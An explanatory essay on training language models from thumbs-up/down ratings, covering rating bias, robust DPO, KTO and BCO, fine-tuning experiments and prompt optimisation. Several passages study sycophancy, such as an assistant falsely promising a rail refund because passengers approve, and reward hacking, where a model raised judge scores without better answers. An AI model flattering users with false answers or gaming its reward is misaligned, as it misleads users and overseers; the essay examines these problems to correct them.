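Likes and dislikes can be reversed at different rates, but those rates need to be the same for every answer. Suppose the 90% answer is long, so raters skim it and get 30% of its ratings wrong, while the 80% answer is short and gets only 5% wrong ratings. The observed shares of likes are then 66% and 77%, so the worse answer ranks higher, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct this.

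### Missing ratings

Most users never rate anything. Suppose 10,000 users each receive an answer and 9,000 of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the company receives 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Only 47% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of the users are satisfied and every rating is sincere. Having ten times as many users would not change that percentage.

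Suppose an answer satisfies 90% of its users, and 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones click a rating. The true odds of satisfaction are 9 to 1, but the odds of a positive rating are 9 × 0.01/0.10, or 0.9 to 1, so only 47% of the ratings are positive. If these two click rates apply to every answer, every score is too low but the answers stay in the right order. If the click rates differ between answers, the order can change. For example, if another answer satisfies 80% of its users, and 2% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied ones click, it gets 67% positive ratings and appears better than the first.

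The standard correction weights each rating by one over the probability that a user with that opinion would leave it. In this example, a like counts 100 times and a dislike 10 times, which restores the totals of 9,000 likes and 1,000 dislikes. The weights that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO are instead meant to balance the two totals. For these counts, they would give a like only 1.1 to 1.7 times the weight of a dislike, whereas the correction gives it 10 times the weight.

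The correction requires both click rates, which the company's log doesn't contain. The same counts would result if 90% of users were satisfied and the click rates were 1% for satisfied users and 10% for dissatisfied ones, or if 50% were satisfied and the rates were 1.8% and 2%. The company could find out which is right by asking a random sample of users about their answers and getting nearly all of them to reply. It would need a separate sample for each kind of question on which people click differently. Large weights also magnify the effect of mistaken clicks, since one accidental thumbs-up counts as 100 satisfied users.

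Treating a missing rating as a dislike would be worse. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this point about signals such as copying an answer, because a satisfied user may not copy it. Some answers are also more likely than others to draw a reaction. Existing methods for handling unlabelled examples often assume there is no selection bias. Methods for correcting selection bias need explicit labels, and thumbs ratings at least include explicit dislikes.

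### Bias that raters share

This example again uses the passenger whose train was 20 minutes late, with invented figures. Among such passengers, 40% would approve of the correct refusal and 60% would approve of a false promise of money. Everyone rates, and nobody gives the wrong rating by mistake.

After 10 ratings of each answer, the false promise has more likes with a probability of 76%, the two tie with a probability of 12%, and the refusal leads with a probability of 13%. After 100 ratings of each, the probability that the false promise leads rises to 99.7%. The refusal is correct about the refund rule, but passengers like it less, so it can lead only by chance, and this becomes less likely as the company collects more ratings.

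Weighting for missing clicks doesn't help, because the passengers who didn't rate have the same preference as those who did. Checking whether raters agree with one another, a common form of quality control, doesn't help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias many annotators in the same direction, and agreement checks don't remove such a bias. A shared stake in the answer can also bias passengers in the same direction.

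### Pooling people who want different things

Sometimes no single answer is right for everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater is. In its hypothetical example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant.

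Their main theorem concerns reward models trained on pooled pairwise preferences. With unlimited data covering all pairs equally, such a model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of voters who prefer it to each alternative. One of their proofs uses three options and, in effect, three groups of raters:

| Share of raters | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Their order |
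|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | a, b, c |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | b, c, a |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | c, b, a |

Option a beats each of the others 60% of the time. Option b beats a 40% of the time and c 90% of the time, for an average of 65%. Option c averages 25%. The model therefore learns the order b, a, c, which no group holds. It puts b first even though 60% of raters prefer a, and a also has the highest average value (6, compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c).

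The theorem doesn't cover thumbs ratings, but they can produce the same result. If everyone gives a thumbs-up to anything they value above 2.5, then b gets a thumbs-up from 90% of raters, a from 60% and c from none. If everyone's threshold is 5 instead, only a gets any. So the pooled order depends on how demanding the raters are as well as on what they want.

Neither kind of feedback records how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. If half of raters value b at 3 more than a and the other half value it at 1 less, b is better on average. If the differences are instead 1 more and 3 less, a is better. The votes split evenly in both cases. Averages aren't always the right goal, since they give people with extreme preferences more influence. Raters can also benefit from lying under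 the Borda count. The 60% group in the table could get its favourite by falsely ranking b last.

One proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer instead of one score. It was tested on comparisons in which some labels marked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no record of which criterion each label used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. With the range model, scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%. A wide range indicates disagreement, but the developer must still decide whose preference should count.

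### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

Chowdhury and colleagues changed the DPO loss so that random flips cancel out on average. If L is the ordinary loss for a pair as labelled, and L′ is the loss with the two answers swapped, their robust DPO uses

[(1 − e) × L − e × L′] / (1 − 2e)

If the model's implied reward favours the better answer in a pair by 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13 with the right label and 2.13 with the wrong one. When 20% of labels are wrong (e = 0.2), the robust loss is −0.54 with the right label and 2.79 with the wrong one. Weighted by how often each label occurs, the robust loss averages 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss on clean data. The correction works only on average. Robust DPO pushes the model harder than ordinary DPO does on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

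In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write favourable film reviews and flipped 40% of the preferences. Robust DPO scored 0.99 on their measure of positive sentiment, as high as ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO trained on the flipped data scored 0.88, and conservative DPO, an older method that adds e × L′ where robust DPO subtracts it, scored 0.83.

The same formula works for single ratings if L′ is the loss for the opposite rating. For KTO with both weights equal to 1, L and L′ add up to 1, so the formula becomes (L − e)/(1 − 2e), which is the ordinary KTO loss shifted and rescaled. At a given reference point, random flips therefore shrink KTO's average gradient without changing its direction, so KTO needs no special version to handle them. Losses with this kind of symmetry were already known to resist label noise in classification, and *On Symmetric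 Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* applies them to pairwise preferences.

When likes and dislikes have different weights, wrong ratings change the ratio between their effects. If a like has weight 4, a dislike has weight 1 and 10% of ratings are wrong, the average push towards a truly liked answer is proportional to 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5. The average push away from a truly disliked answer is proportional to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. The developer intended a ratio of 4 to 1 but gets 7 to 1. Lowering the weight of a like to 2.85 would restore the intended ratio, but the developer needs to know the error rate to calculate that. BCO has a similar problem because it fits the observed share of likes. If 20% of ratings are wrong, it settles on 74% for an answer that 90% of people like, unless the developer corrects the loss.

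These corrections assume that errors are random and occur at one known rate. On real conversations, where nobody knew the rate, Chowdhury and colleagues tried several values and chose the one that worked best. Errors that aren't random are harder to correct for. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which uses an extra parameter to vary how much each pair counts. When *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) made flips depend on answer length, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO once flips reached 20%.

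Newer methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and weights it accordingly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reduces the weight of suspected flips. In its tests, ordinary DPO trained with 30% of labels flipped won 34.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, while the new method averaged about 54% on flipped data. However, at most half of the labels it flagged were wrong.

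Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) proved in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* that ordinary DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO all let a flipped label keep some influence, however low the probability the model assigns to it. Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each label's contribution to the training update by a power of that probability, so the influence of an extremely improbable label falls to zero. KTO's weak response to extreme log-ratios has a similar effect. Hölder-DPO can also estimate the share of flipped labels without a clean dataset for comparison.

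That estimate assumes that a model of the true preferences would assign very low probability to the flipped labels. At the rail company, most passengers prefer the false promise, so a model trained on their choices would assign low probability to the honest minority's labels. A method that discards improbable labels could then remove the minority's labels, which are the best evidence in the data.

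### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when a reward model has absorbed such a bias. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, as the assistant would if it promised money to a passenger who already thinks that a 20-minute delay earns a refund. Let a be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the false belief. Let M₁ be the average of e^(s/β) over those answers and M₀ the average over answers that correct the user, where e is now the base of natural logarithms, s is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Under the exact solution given earlier for reward-model training, the share of agreeing answers changes by

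a × (1 − a) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(s/β) over all answers. For the earlier rail example, with scores of +1 for the false promise and −1 for the refusal, the formula gives the same rise from 10% to 45% at β = 1. A model that never agrees with false beliefs gives training nothing to amplify, since a is then zero.

When training is gentle, the share of agreeing answers rises if they score higher on average than corrections, and falls if they score lower. Under stronger training, a few very high scores can raise that share even when the average is lower. Suppose half of the reference model's answers agree and the other half are corrections. Every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and the rest score +3. Agreeing answers then score lower on average (−0.6), and with β = 10 their share falls slightly, to 49%. With β = 1 it rises to 70%, which a developer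 who checked only the average scores would not expect.

Reranking has a similar effect. If 10% of drafts agree with the user and those drafts always score highest, the highest-scoring of eight drafts agrees with the user 57% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues trace the higher scores to comparisons between an answer that agrees with a mistaken belief and one that corrects it. They conjecture that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater then shares the mistaken belief. Users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating answers to their own prompts, although the paper doesn't test the conjecture.

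The paper also tests how common the bias toward agreeing with users' mistakes is in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of drafts increased sycophancy. On the rest it reduced sycophancy, so the same training signal can make a model more honest on some questions and less honest on others.

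The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps such answers from becoming more common is β × log(M₁/M₀). In the rail example this is 2, which returns the false promise to its original rate of 10%. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs. The rail company could check beliefs against its refund rules and train records, but a general-purpose assistant has no such records for most of what its users believe.

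## Fine-tuning experiments on fixed datasets

A thumbs-up carries less information than a comparison between two answers. To measure how much this affects fine-tuning, researchers train copies of one model on a fixed dataset of judgements by different methods and compare the results. Models trained on single ratings usually perform about as well as models trained on pairs. In the best-known experiments, though, the researchers made the single ratings by splitting pairs, so nobody had rated an answer by itself.

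### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO and DPO on seven models from two families, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion weights) and Llama (7 to 30 billion). Their training data combined three public collections of pairwise preferences. They split every pair into one like and one dislike, so both methods learned from the same text. They rightly called this split naive, since the losing answer in a pair may be good.

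GPT-4 served as the judge model, a language model that grades answers in place of a person. It compared the trained model's answer to each test question with a preferred answer from the dataset. When the researchers first fine-tuned a model to imitate liked answers and then applied KTO or DPO, the two methods did about equally well at every size. When they skipped the first step, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion weights, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. DPO needs that first step, and without it the DPO-trained models rambled and invented whole conversations. This part of KTO's lead therefore comes from using DPO in a way that isn't recommended.

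The ties are also weaker evidence than they seem, because two methods will tie if neither improves the model much. In a related comparison, DPO and several other methods hardly improved on plain imitation in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-generated preferences. Only AlpacaEval 2 used a judge model; the other tests have fixed correct answers. All figures below are percentages.

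| Test | Plain fine-tuning | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

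KTO's advantage is large in maths and reasoning, negligible in knowledge and coding, and negative on TydiQA.

Contradictory preferences may partly explain why KTO can outperform DPO despite using less information. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that DPO can still settle on a model that produces B more often, if the reference model favoured B by a factor of more than (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 0.1 that factor is 58, which takes a difference of only about 2% per token over a 200-token answer. KTO with equal weights would learn to always produce A. By the same reasoning, DPO should do better when preferences are clean and consistent, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

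### Throwing away likes and second answers

Since the rated answers came from pairs, KTO might have benefited from seeing a good and a bad answer to every question. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by training the 7-billion-weight Llama after randomly discarding up to 90% of the liked answers, which left about one like for every ten dislikes. With each like weighted 13.33 times as heavily as each dislike to compensate, KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs.

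They then used KTO to train another model, Mistral 7B, on OpenAssistant, one of the three collections, keeping only one answer to each prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's own in 63.1% of cases, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data, 60.0% for DPO and 52.5% for the model before training. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so KTO didn't clearly beat DPO, but it matched DPO with about a quarter of the data and no pairs.

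Workers at an annotation service also judged some of the answers, making 214 comparisons for each method. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for DPO. That difference is statistically significant, while the difference GPT-4 found was not. GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgements only 66–69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A judge that disagrees with people this often can rank two methods correctly and still misjudge how much better one is. The human comparisons were also limited because the researchers left out questions that required specialised knowledge, such as coding, where an ordinary rater is least likely to notice a wrong answer.

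### BCO on split pairs and on annotators' scores

Jung and colleagues compared BCO, KTO and DPO on four newer models (two Llama and two Qwen) with 3 to 8 billion weights. GPT-4o was the judge. On two paired datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, BCO did about as well as DPO. KTO improved on plain imitation but mostly fell short of DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues had found that KTO did better than DPO on UltraFeedback, but they used a different model and mostly different tests.

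The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement. Jung and colleagues used DPO's usual learning rate for every method on these datasets, which is a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues, who invented KTO, recommend for it. Using the same rate for every method can disadvantage those that need a different one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Ethayarajh and colleagues also used DPO's rate in their main comparison, and KTO still performed competitively.

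Answer length also complicates the comparison. After training on Capybara, the smaller Llama model wrote answers averaging 417 tokens with BCO, 387 with DPO and 323 with KTO. Jung and colleagues observed that performance rose roughly in proportion to length. They told GPT-4o to ignore length, but it's impossible to tell from a win rate whether it did.

Their third dataset, HelpSteer2, is closer to real ratings. Most of its prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users shared online, and annotators scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers counted a 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. For DPO, they paired the two answers to each prompt and dropped pairs with equal scores. This left 7,221 pairs, or 14,442 rated answers, 39% of which had a thumbs-up.

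With ties removed, at most one answer in a pair can have a 4, so those figures imply that both answers got a thumbs-down in about 23% of the pairs, which never happens in split pairs. For pairs with two thumbs-down, DPO trained the model to prefer the better answer, while KTO and BCO trained it to avoid both. BCO beat DPO on all four models, and KTO beat DPO only on the small ones. The comparison may understate the value of single ratings, because the researchers also removed tied pairs from KTO's and BCO's data, although only DPO can't use them.

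KTO may have been at a disadvantage on this dataset. The paper reports a weight of 1.58 on thumbs-downs, which were already the majority. Unless this is a misprint and the weight was applied to thumbs-ups, the ratio of weighted thumbs-ups to weighted thumbs-downs was 0.4, far below the recommended range of 1 to 1.5.

Jung and colleagues also used HelpSteer2 to train two models that their makers had already turned into assistants, then ran three standard chat tests, all of which rely on judge models:

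| Model | Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 |
| | DPO | 8.17 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| | KTO | 8.24 | 23.4 | 27.8 |
| | BCO | 8.32 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 8.40 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| | KTO | 8.30 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| | BCO | 8.59 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO has the best score in most columns, but the Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about 2 points either way, and all three methods lowered Qwen's AlpacaEval score. In both papers, the inventors' own method did best. Jung and colleagues tested KTO as outsiders, although they have a rival method, while the BCO results here come only from its inventors.

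### Earlier experiments with chatbots

Before KTO and BCO, researchers tried to improve chatbots using judgements of single replies rather than split preference pairs. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a small-talk chatbot that chose its replies from things people had said. Crowdworkers rated 1,000 of its replies from 1 to 5, and a classifier learned from these ratings to predict from the user's next message whether they were satisfied. If the classifier predicted that the user was satisfied, the chatbot saved the message as an example of what a person would say. Otherwise, the chatbot asked the user what it should have said and saved the answer.

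In the test, the chatbot had to pick a person's actual next remark from 20 candidates. After training on 20,000 examples of people talking to each other, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 of the users' messages raised this to 35.4%, adding 60,000 of their suggestions instead raised it to 37.8%, and adding both raised it to 39.7%.

Hancock and colleagues also trained the chatbot on its own replies that users seemed to like. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. When they instead added a similar number of unselected replies, it fell to 19.3%, so selecting for satisfaction reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. Adding the liked replies to a larger set of 131,000 human examples also lowered accuracy, from 44.7% to 40.4%.

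The selection was poor because approval is hard to detect in conversation. Annoyed users tend to write similar things, such as "what are you talking about?", whereas satisfied users just carry on. Even after training on more than 34,000 ratings, when the classifier was set to find at least a tenth of the excellent replies, at most 70% of the replies it picked were excellent. An explicit thumbs-up would avoid this problem. The test also put the chatbot's own replies at a disadvantage, because it rewarded replies that sounded like a person, whether or not they would have pleased the user. The experiment is therefore more a warning about inferring approval from conversation than about using ratings.

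Xu and colleagues, whose crowdworkers marked every reply directly, trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different kinds of feedback and compared the results. Each chatbot had about 3 billion weights. They tested the chatbots in new conversations with crowdworkers, and the table gives the percentage of replies the crowdworkers marked good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
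|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Good/bad marks, with reranking | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Good/bad marks, with DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Written criticism | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Faults in particular components | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Component faults and good/bad marks, with DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Good/bad ratings helped BlenderBot 2 less than corrected replies did, but helped SeeKeR more. The best results came from combining the ratings with more specific feedback.

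However, crowdworkers also scored each whole conversation out of 5, and training on the marks barely changed those scores. With DIRECTOR trained on marks alone, BlenderBot 2's average went from 3.09 to 3.07 and SeeKeR's from 3.52 to 3.48. Feedback about components raised the averages to 3.35 and 3.64. Training on marks for single replies thus earned more good marks for single replies, from the same kind of crowdworker, without making the conversations seem better, so a company that tracked only its thumbs-up rate would have missed the lack of improvement in whole conversations.

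### What a written criticism adds

For both chatbots, training on written criticism worked less well than training on good/bad marks with DIRECTOR. This is surprising, because people who write criticism explain what was wrong. Written criticism did worse partly because Xu and colleagues trained the chatbots to predict it, hoping this would indirectly improve their replies.

Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, used the criticism from the same conversations more directly. They kept all the written criticism but only a fifth of the marks and corrections, to imitate users who seldom rate replies. One model predicted the missing marks, and a second rewrote bad replies using the users' criticism. The researchers then trained BlenderBot 2 on the results. Crowdworkers marked 41.9% of its replies good, or 45.5% when the researchers used DIRECTOR to train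 on the bad replies too. The higher figure is close to the 47.0% in the table, which required feedback on every reply.

The criticism itself contributed only part of this gain, because the rewriting model could often improve a reply from the conversation alone. Its rewritten replies scored 20.2 out of 100 for words shared with people's own corrections when it was given the criticism, and 18.4 when it wasn't.

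In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) arrange newer training methods along a "compression spectrum", which runs from learning on the full text of a criticism to learning on a single number. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two ends directly. Their method extends the conditional fine-tuning described earlier by replacing the "good" or "bad" marker with a whole comment. When the model is used, the developer supplies a favourable comment such as "correct and clear". For each answer, GPT-5-nano wrote a casual comment in the style of a user and a careful one in the style of a reviewer, then gave a numerical score.

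Qwen2.5-7B had 27.0% accuracy on five sets of maths problems before training. Training on comments about a fixed set of answers raised this to 28.8%, while imitating only the correct answers, which uses one bit per answer, raised it to 30.4%. When the model went on to write new answers and receive new feedback, accuracy reached 38.7% with comments and 38.4% with scores. In a separate test, replacing reviewer-style comments with user-style ones lowered accuracy from 35.3% to 32.8%.

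Reducing a comment to a number therefore lost almost nothing in this experiment. But the loss should be smallest in maths, where the most important fact about an answer is whether it is right, which one bit can record. Training on comments also had a drawback, because when the favourable comments praised concise answers, the model's answers grew shorter and shorter and training became unstable. The model trained on scores earned higher scores from GPT-5-nano than the model trained on comments, but with no gain in accuracy. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the task better.

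The most useful part of a written comment for the rail company would be the passenger's reason, which a thumbs-down leaves out. We can't tell from GPT-5-nano's comments how useful such reasons are, because it wasn't a real passenger who could lose a fare.

### Why split pairs differ from clicks

Splitting a preference pair gives its question one liked answer and one disliked answer. If the rail company's data came from split pairs, the question about the 20-minute delay would have one liked refusal and one disliked refusal, however much passengers hated the rule. In a log of real clicks, nearly every refusal would have a thumbs-down. A model trained on split pairs therefore never has to learn from dislikes that users gave only because they were disappointed by the news.

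Keeping one answer per prompt doesn't change this. The label still comes from a comparison with a second answer, which the researchers then hid, so an answer is as likely to be liked as disliked whatever the question. Discarding 90% of the likes imitates the shortage of likes in a real log, but the discarding was random, so a single weight could correct for it. A single weight can't correct for click rates that differ between answers. HelpSteer2 is more realistic in one respect, because annotators scored each answer on an absolute scale, so every answer to a hard question could get a thumbs-down. But the annotators weren't rating answers to their own questions, and no ratings are missing because a user didn't bother to give one. Jung and colleagues name the lack of real-world tests with binary ratings as their main limitation.

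These experiments show only that a developer has little reason to pay for second answers if its ratings of single answers are as reliable as the comparisons in a public dataset.

Shi and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how closely crowdworkers' feedback resembles that of real users. Their classifier judged whether a reply was good from the conversation and the user's next message. On crowdworkers' conversations, its accuracy was 96%, with good and bad replies weighted equally. Accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, on 923 crowdworker-checked replies from the public deployment of a later chatbot, BlenderBot 3. Unlike the public, the crowdworkers in the training data had to explain what was wrong with every bad reply.

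## Improving prompts with rated answers

A company that can't or doesn't want to change a model's weights can still use its ratings to improve the prompt. Most methods of prompt optimisation repeat the same loop. The developer collects rated answers that the assistant wrote under the current prompt. A language model reads the poorly rated answers, describes what in the prompt might have caused the problem, and writes several new prompts to fix it. Software runs each new prompt on a set of questions, scores the answers, and keeps the best prompts for the next round. After the last round, the developer tests the best prompt on questions that weren't used in the search.

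### Ten rated refund answers

Suppose the rail company's log contains ten rated answers to passengers who asked for a refund. The last column, which a real log would lack, shows whether each answer follows the company's 30-minute rule.

| Delay (minutes) | Answer | Rating | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Bare refusal | Thumbs-down | Yes |
| 20 | Bare refusal | Thumbs-down | Yes |
| 25 | Bare refusal | Thumbs-down | Yes |
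| 35 | Bare refusal | Thumbs-down | No |
| 15 | Refusal that explains the rule and mentions the complaints procedure | Thumbs-up | Yes |
| 28 | Refusal that explains the rule and mentions the complaints procedure | Thumbs-down | Yes |
| 10 | Promise of a refund | Thumbs-up | No |
| 20 | Promise of a refund | Thumbs-up | No |
| 40 | Claim form | Thumbs-up | Yes |
| 65 | Claim form | Thumbs-up | Yes |

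A model could infer from the ten ratings either that passengers dislike all refusals or that they dislike only unexplained ones. Each theory fits nine ratings. The thumbs-up at 15 minutes contradicts the first theory, and the thumbs-down at 28 minutes contradicts the second.

The theory about explanations leads to a useful edit: "Compare the delay with the 30-minute limit before answering. If it is shorter, explain the rule and mention the complaints procedure." This edit would also help the passenger who was 35 minutes late and should have received a claim form. The theory about refusals leads to a harmful one: "Avoid refusing refunds."

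Now suppose the company tries each prompt on 100 new passengers, and everyone rates the answer. Sixty had delays under 30 minutes, and the other 40 had longer delays and are owed money. A bare refusal pleases 20% of the passengers with short delays, an explained refusal 40% and a false promise 60%. A claim form pleases 90% of those who are owed money. The original prompt wrongly refuses four of the 40, and none of those four is pleased.

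| Prompt | Thumbs-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | 96% |
| With the useful edit | 60% | 100% |
| With the harmful edit | 72% | 40% |

If the company chooses the prompt with the highest approval, it will pick the harmful edit. Testing on new passengers doesn't expose the mistake, because they want refunds as much as the old ones did. To avoid it, the company can check the answers against its own rules and train records, reject any prompt that gives more wrong answers than the current one, and then choose the remaining prompt with the highest approval.

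### Edits from written criticism

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method that imitates gradient descent in words. It runs the current prompt on a batch of examples and shows a language model the errors, four at a time. The model writes four descriptions of what might be wrong with the prompt. For each description, it edits the prompt to fix the supposed fault, then paraphrases the result twice. ProTeGi keeps a random eight of the new prompts from each parent prompt, tests them and carries the best four into the next round, for six rounds in total. Carrying several candidates forward is called beam search, and it means an edit that looks second-best now can still lead to a better prompt later.

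Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on GPT-3.5 Turbo with four classification tasks: detecting English hate speech, fake news, Arabic sarcasm and attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. Each task had 50 examples for development and 150 for testing. ProTeGi raised the score of the starting prompt by 15.3% on average and by up to 31%. It also scored 3.9% higher on average than a search that proposed new prompts without any criticism. On fake news, keeping four candidate prompts gave a score of 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.63 for keeping only the best one.

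These figures probably overstate the method's performance a little, because they are the highest test scores among the four final prompts. A developer has to choose one of the four before seeing how it does on new cases.

The experiment also had the advantage of inputs with correct labels, such as whether a comment is hate speech. These labels don't depend on the prompt, so software can score any new prompt against them. Thumbs ratings can't be reused this way because each one applies to a particular answer, and a new prompt will produce different answers.

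ProTeGi also learns only from failures. All five failures in the rail company's log are refusals, so ProTeGi would never show the model the explained refusal that earned a thumbs-up. *Introducing MAPO* (2024) describes a variant that draws its descriptions from correct answers, three at a time. On the rail data, this variant would show the model the explained refusal, but it would also present the two false promises as successes. Showing the model liked and disliked answers to similar questions side by side would give it a better chance of finding the right theory, though the ten ratings above would still fit two theories.

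*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the diagnosing model much more information: the reasoning and searches that led to each answer, along with any text that the scoring produced, such as an error message or a list of unmet requirements. GEPA tests each new prompt on the small batch of cases it was based on. If the score improves, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool of candidates and runs it on a larger validation set.

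To choose the next prompt to revise, GEPA finds the candidates that score highest on each validation case, discards any that another candidate makes redundant, and picks at random among the rest, favouring those that lead on more cases. Suppose one rail prompt answers eight of ten validation questions correctly but fails on the rare ticket that entitles its holder to a refund after 20 minutes, while another answers only six correctly, including that one. A search guided by average scores would drop the second prompt, but GEPA keeps it and can later merge it with the first. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average, so the instruction about the rare ticket is lost unless that candidate has acquired it.

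Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including solving maths problems, answering questions that need several documents, and protecting private information. On Qwen3 8B, it scored 6% higher on average than fine-tuning with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, and up to 20% higher on single tasks. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored runs of the system), and GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer. GEPA also improved on the starting prompts by 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time.

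These experiments used automatic scores. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that when people explain their ratings, GEPA can use the explanations to guide its edits. This is plausible, because a passenger's comment such as "I know the rule, but nobody told me how to complain" would show which theory about the ten ratings is right.

### Gains that don't last

The more prompts a search tries, the more likely the winner scored highest by chance. If 20 candidate prompts each truly please 70% of passengers and each receives 25 ratings, the best will appear to please about 86% on average. With new ratings, it would average 70%. Only the held-out test gives an unbiased estimate, and only until the developer starts using it to choose between prompts.

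*Exploring Prompt Optimization* (Maniar and Fu-Hinthorn, 2025) tested five methods of improving prompts for GPT-4o mini on five tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as sending support emails to the right employee. On tasks that depended on rules the model could not have known, accuracy could about triple. But for most combinations of method and model, the margin of error on the overall gain included a loss. On the task with ten possible employees, one method made the prompt worse when GPT-4o wrote the edits, probably because the edits were fitted to details of the training emails. In another case, the prompt with the best development score did poorly on the test. Maniar and Fu-Hinthorn noticed that runs whose scores quickly approached perfection were the most likely to have overfitted.

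Their simplest method put up to 50 solved examples into the prompt, without any diagnosis. It gave the most reliable improvement on an easy email-sorting task. A developer can do the same with well-rated answers, though at the rail company someone would first have to remove the false promises from them. Examples show tone and fine distinctions that are hard to put into a rule, but they make every request longer and therefore more expensive.

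An edit can also fix one kind of answer and break another. *SIPDO* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by testing every revision twice. The new prompt must first correct the current failures, then answer every earlier example correctly. If it fails an earlier example, the model uses that example to revise the prompt again. A language model writes the examples and makes them gradually harder, so SIPDO uses no human ratings. With GPT-4o, it scored 93.8% on machine learning exam questions, against 90.1% for the best competing method, and tied with the competing methods on biology at 96.5%.

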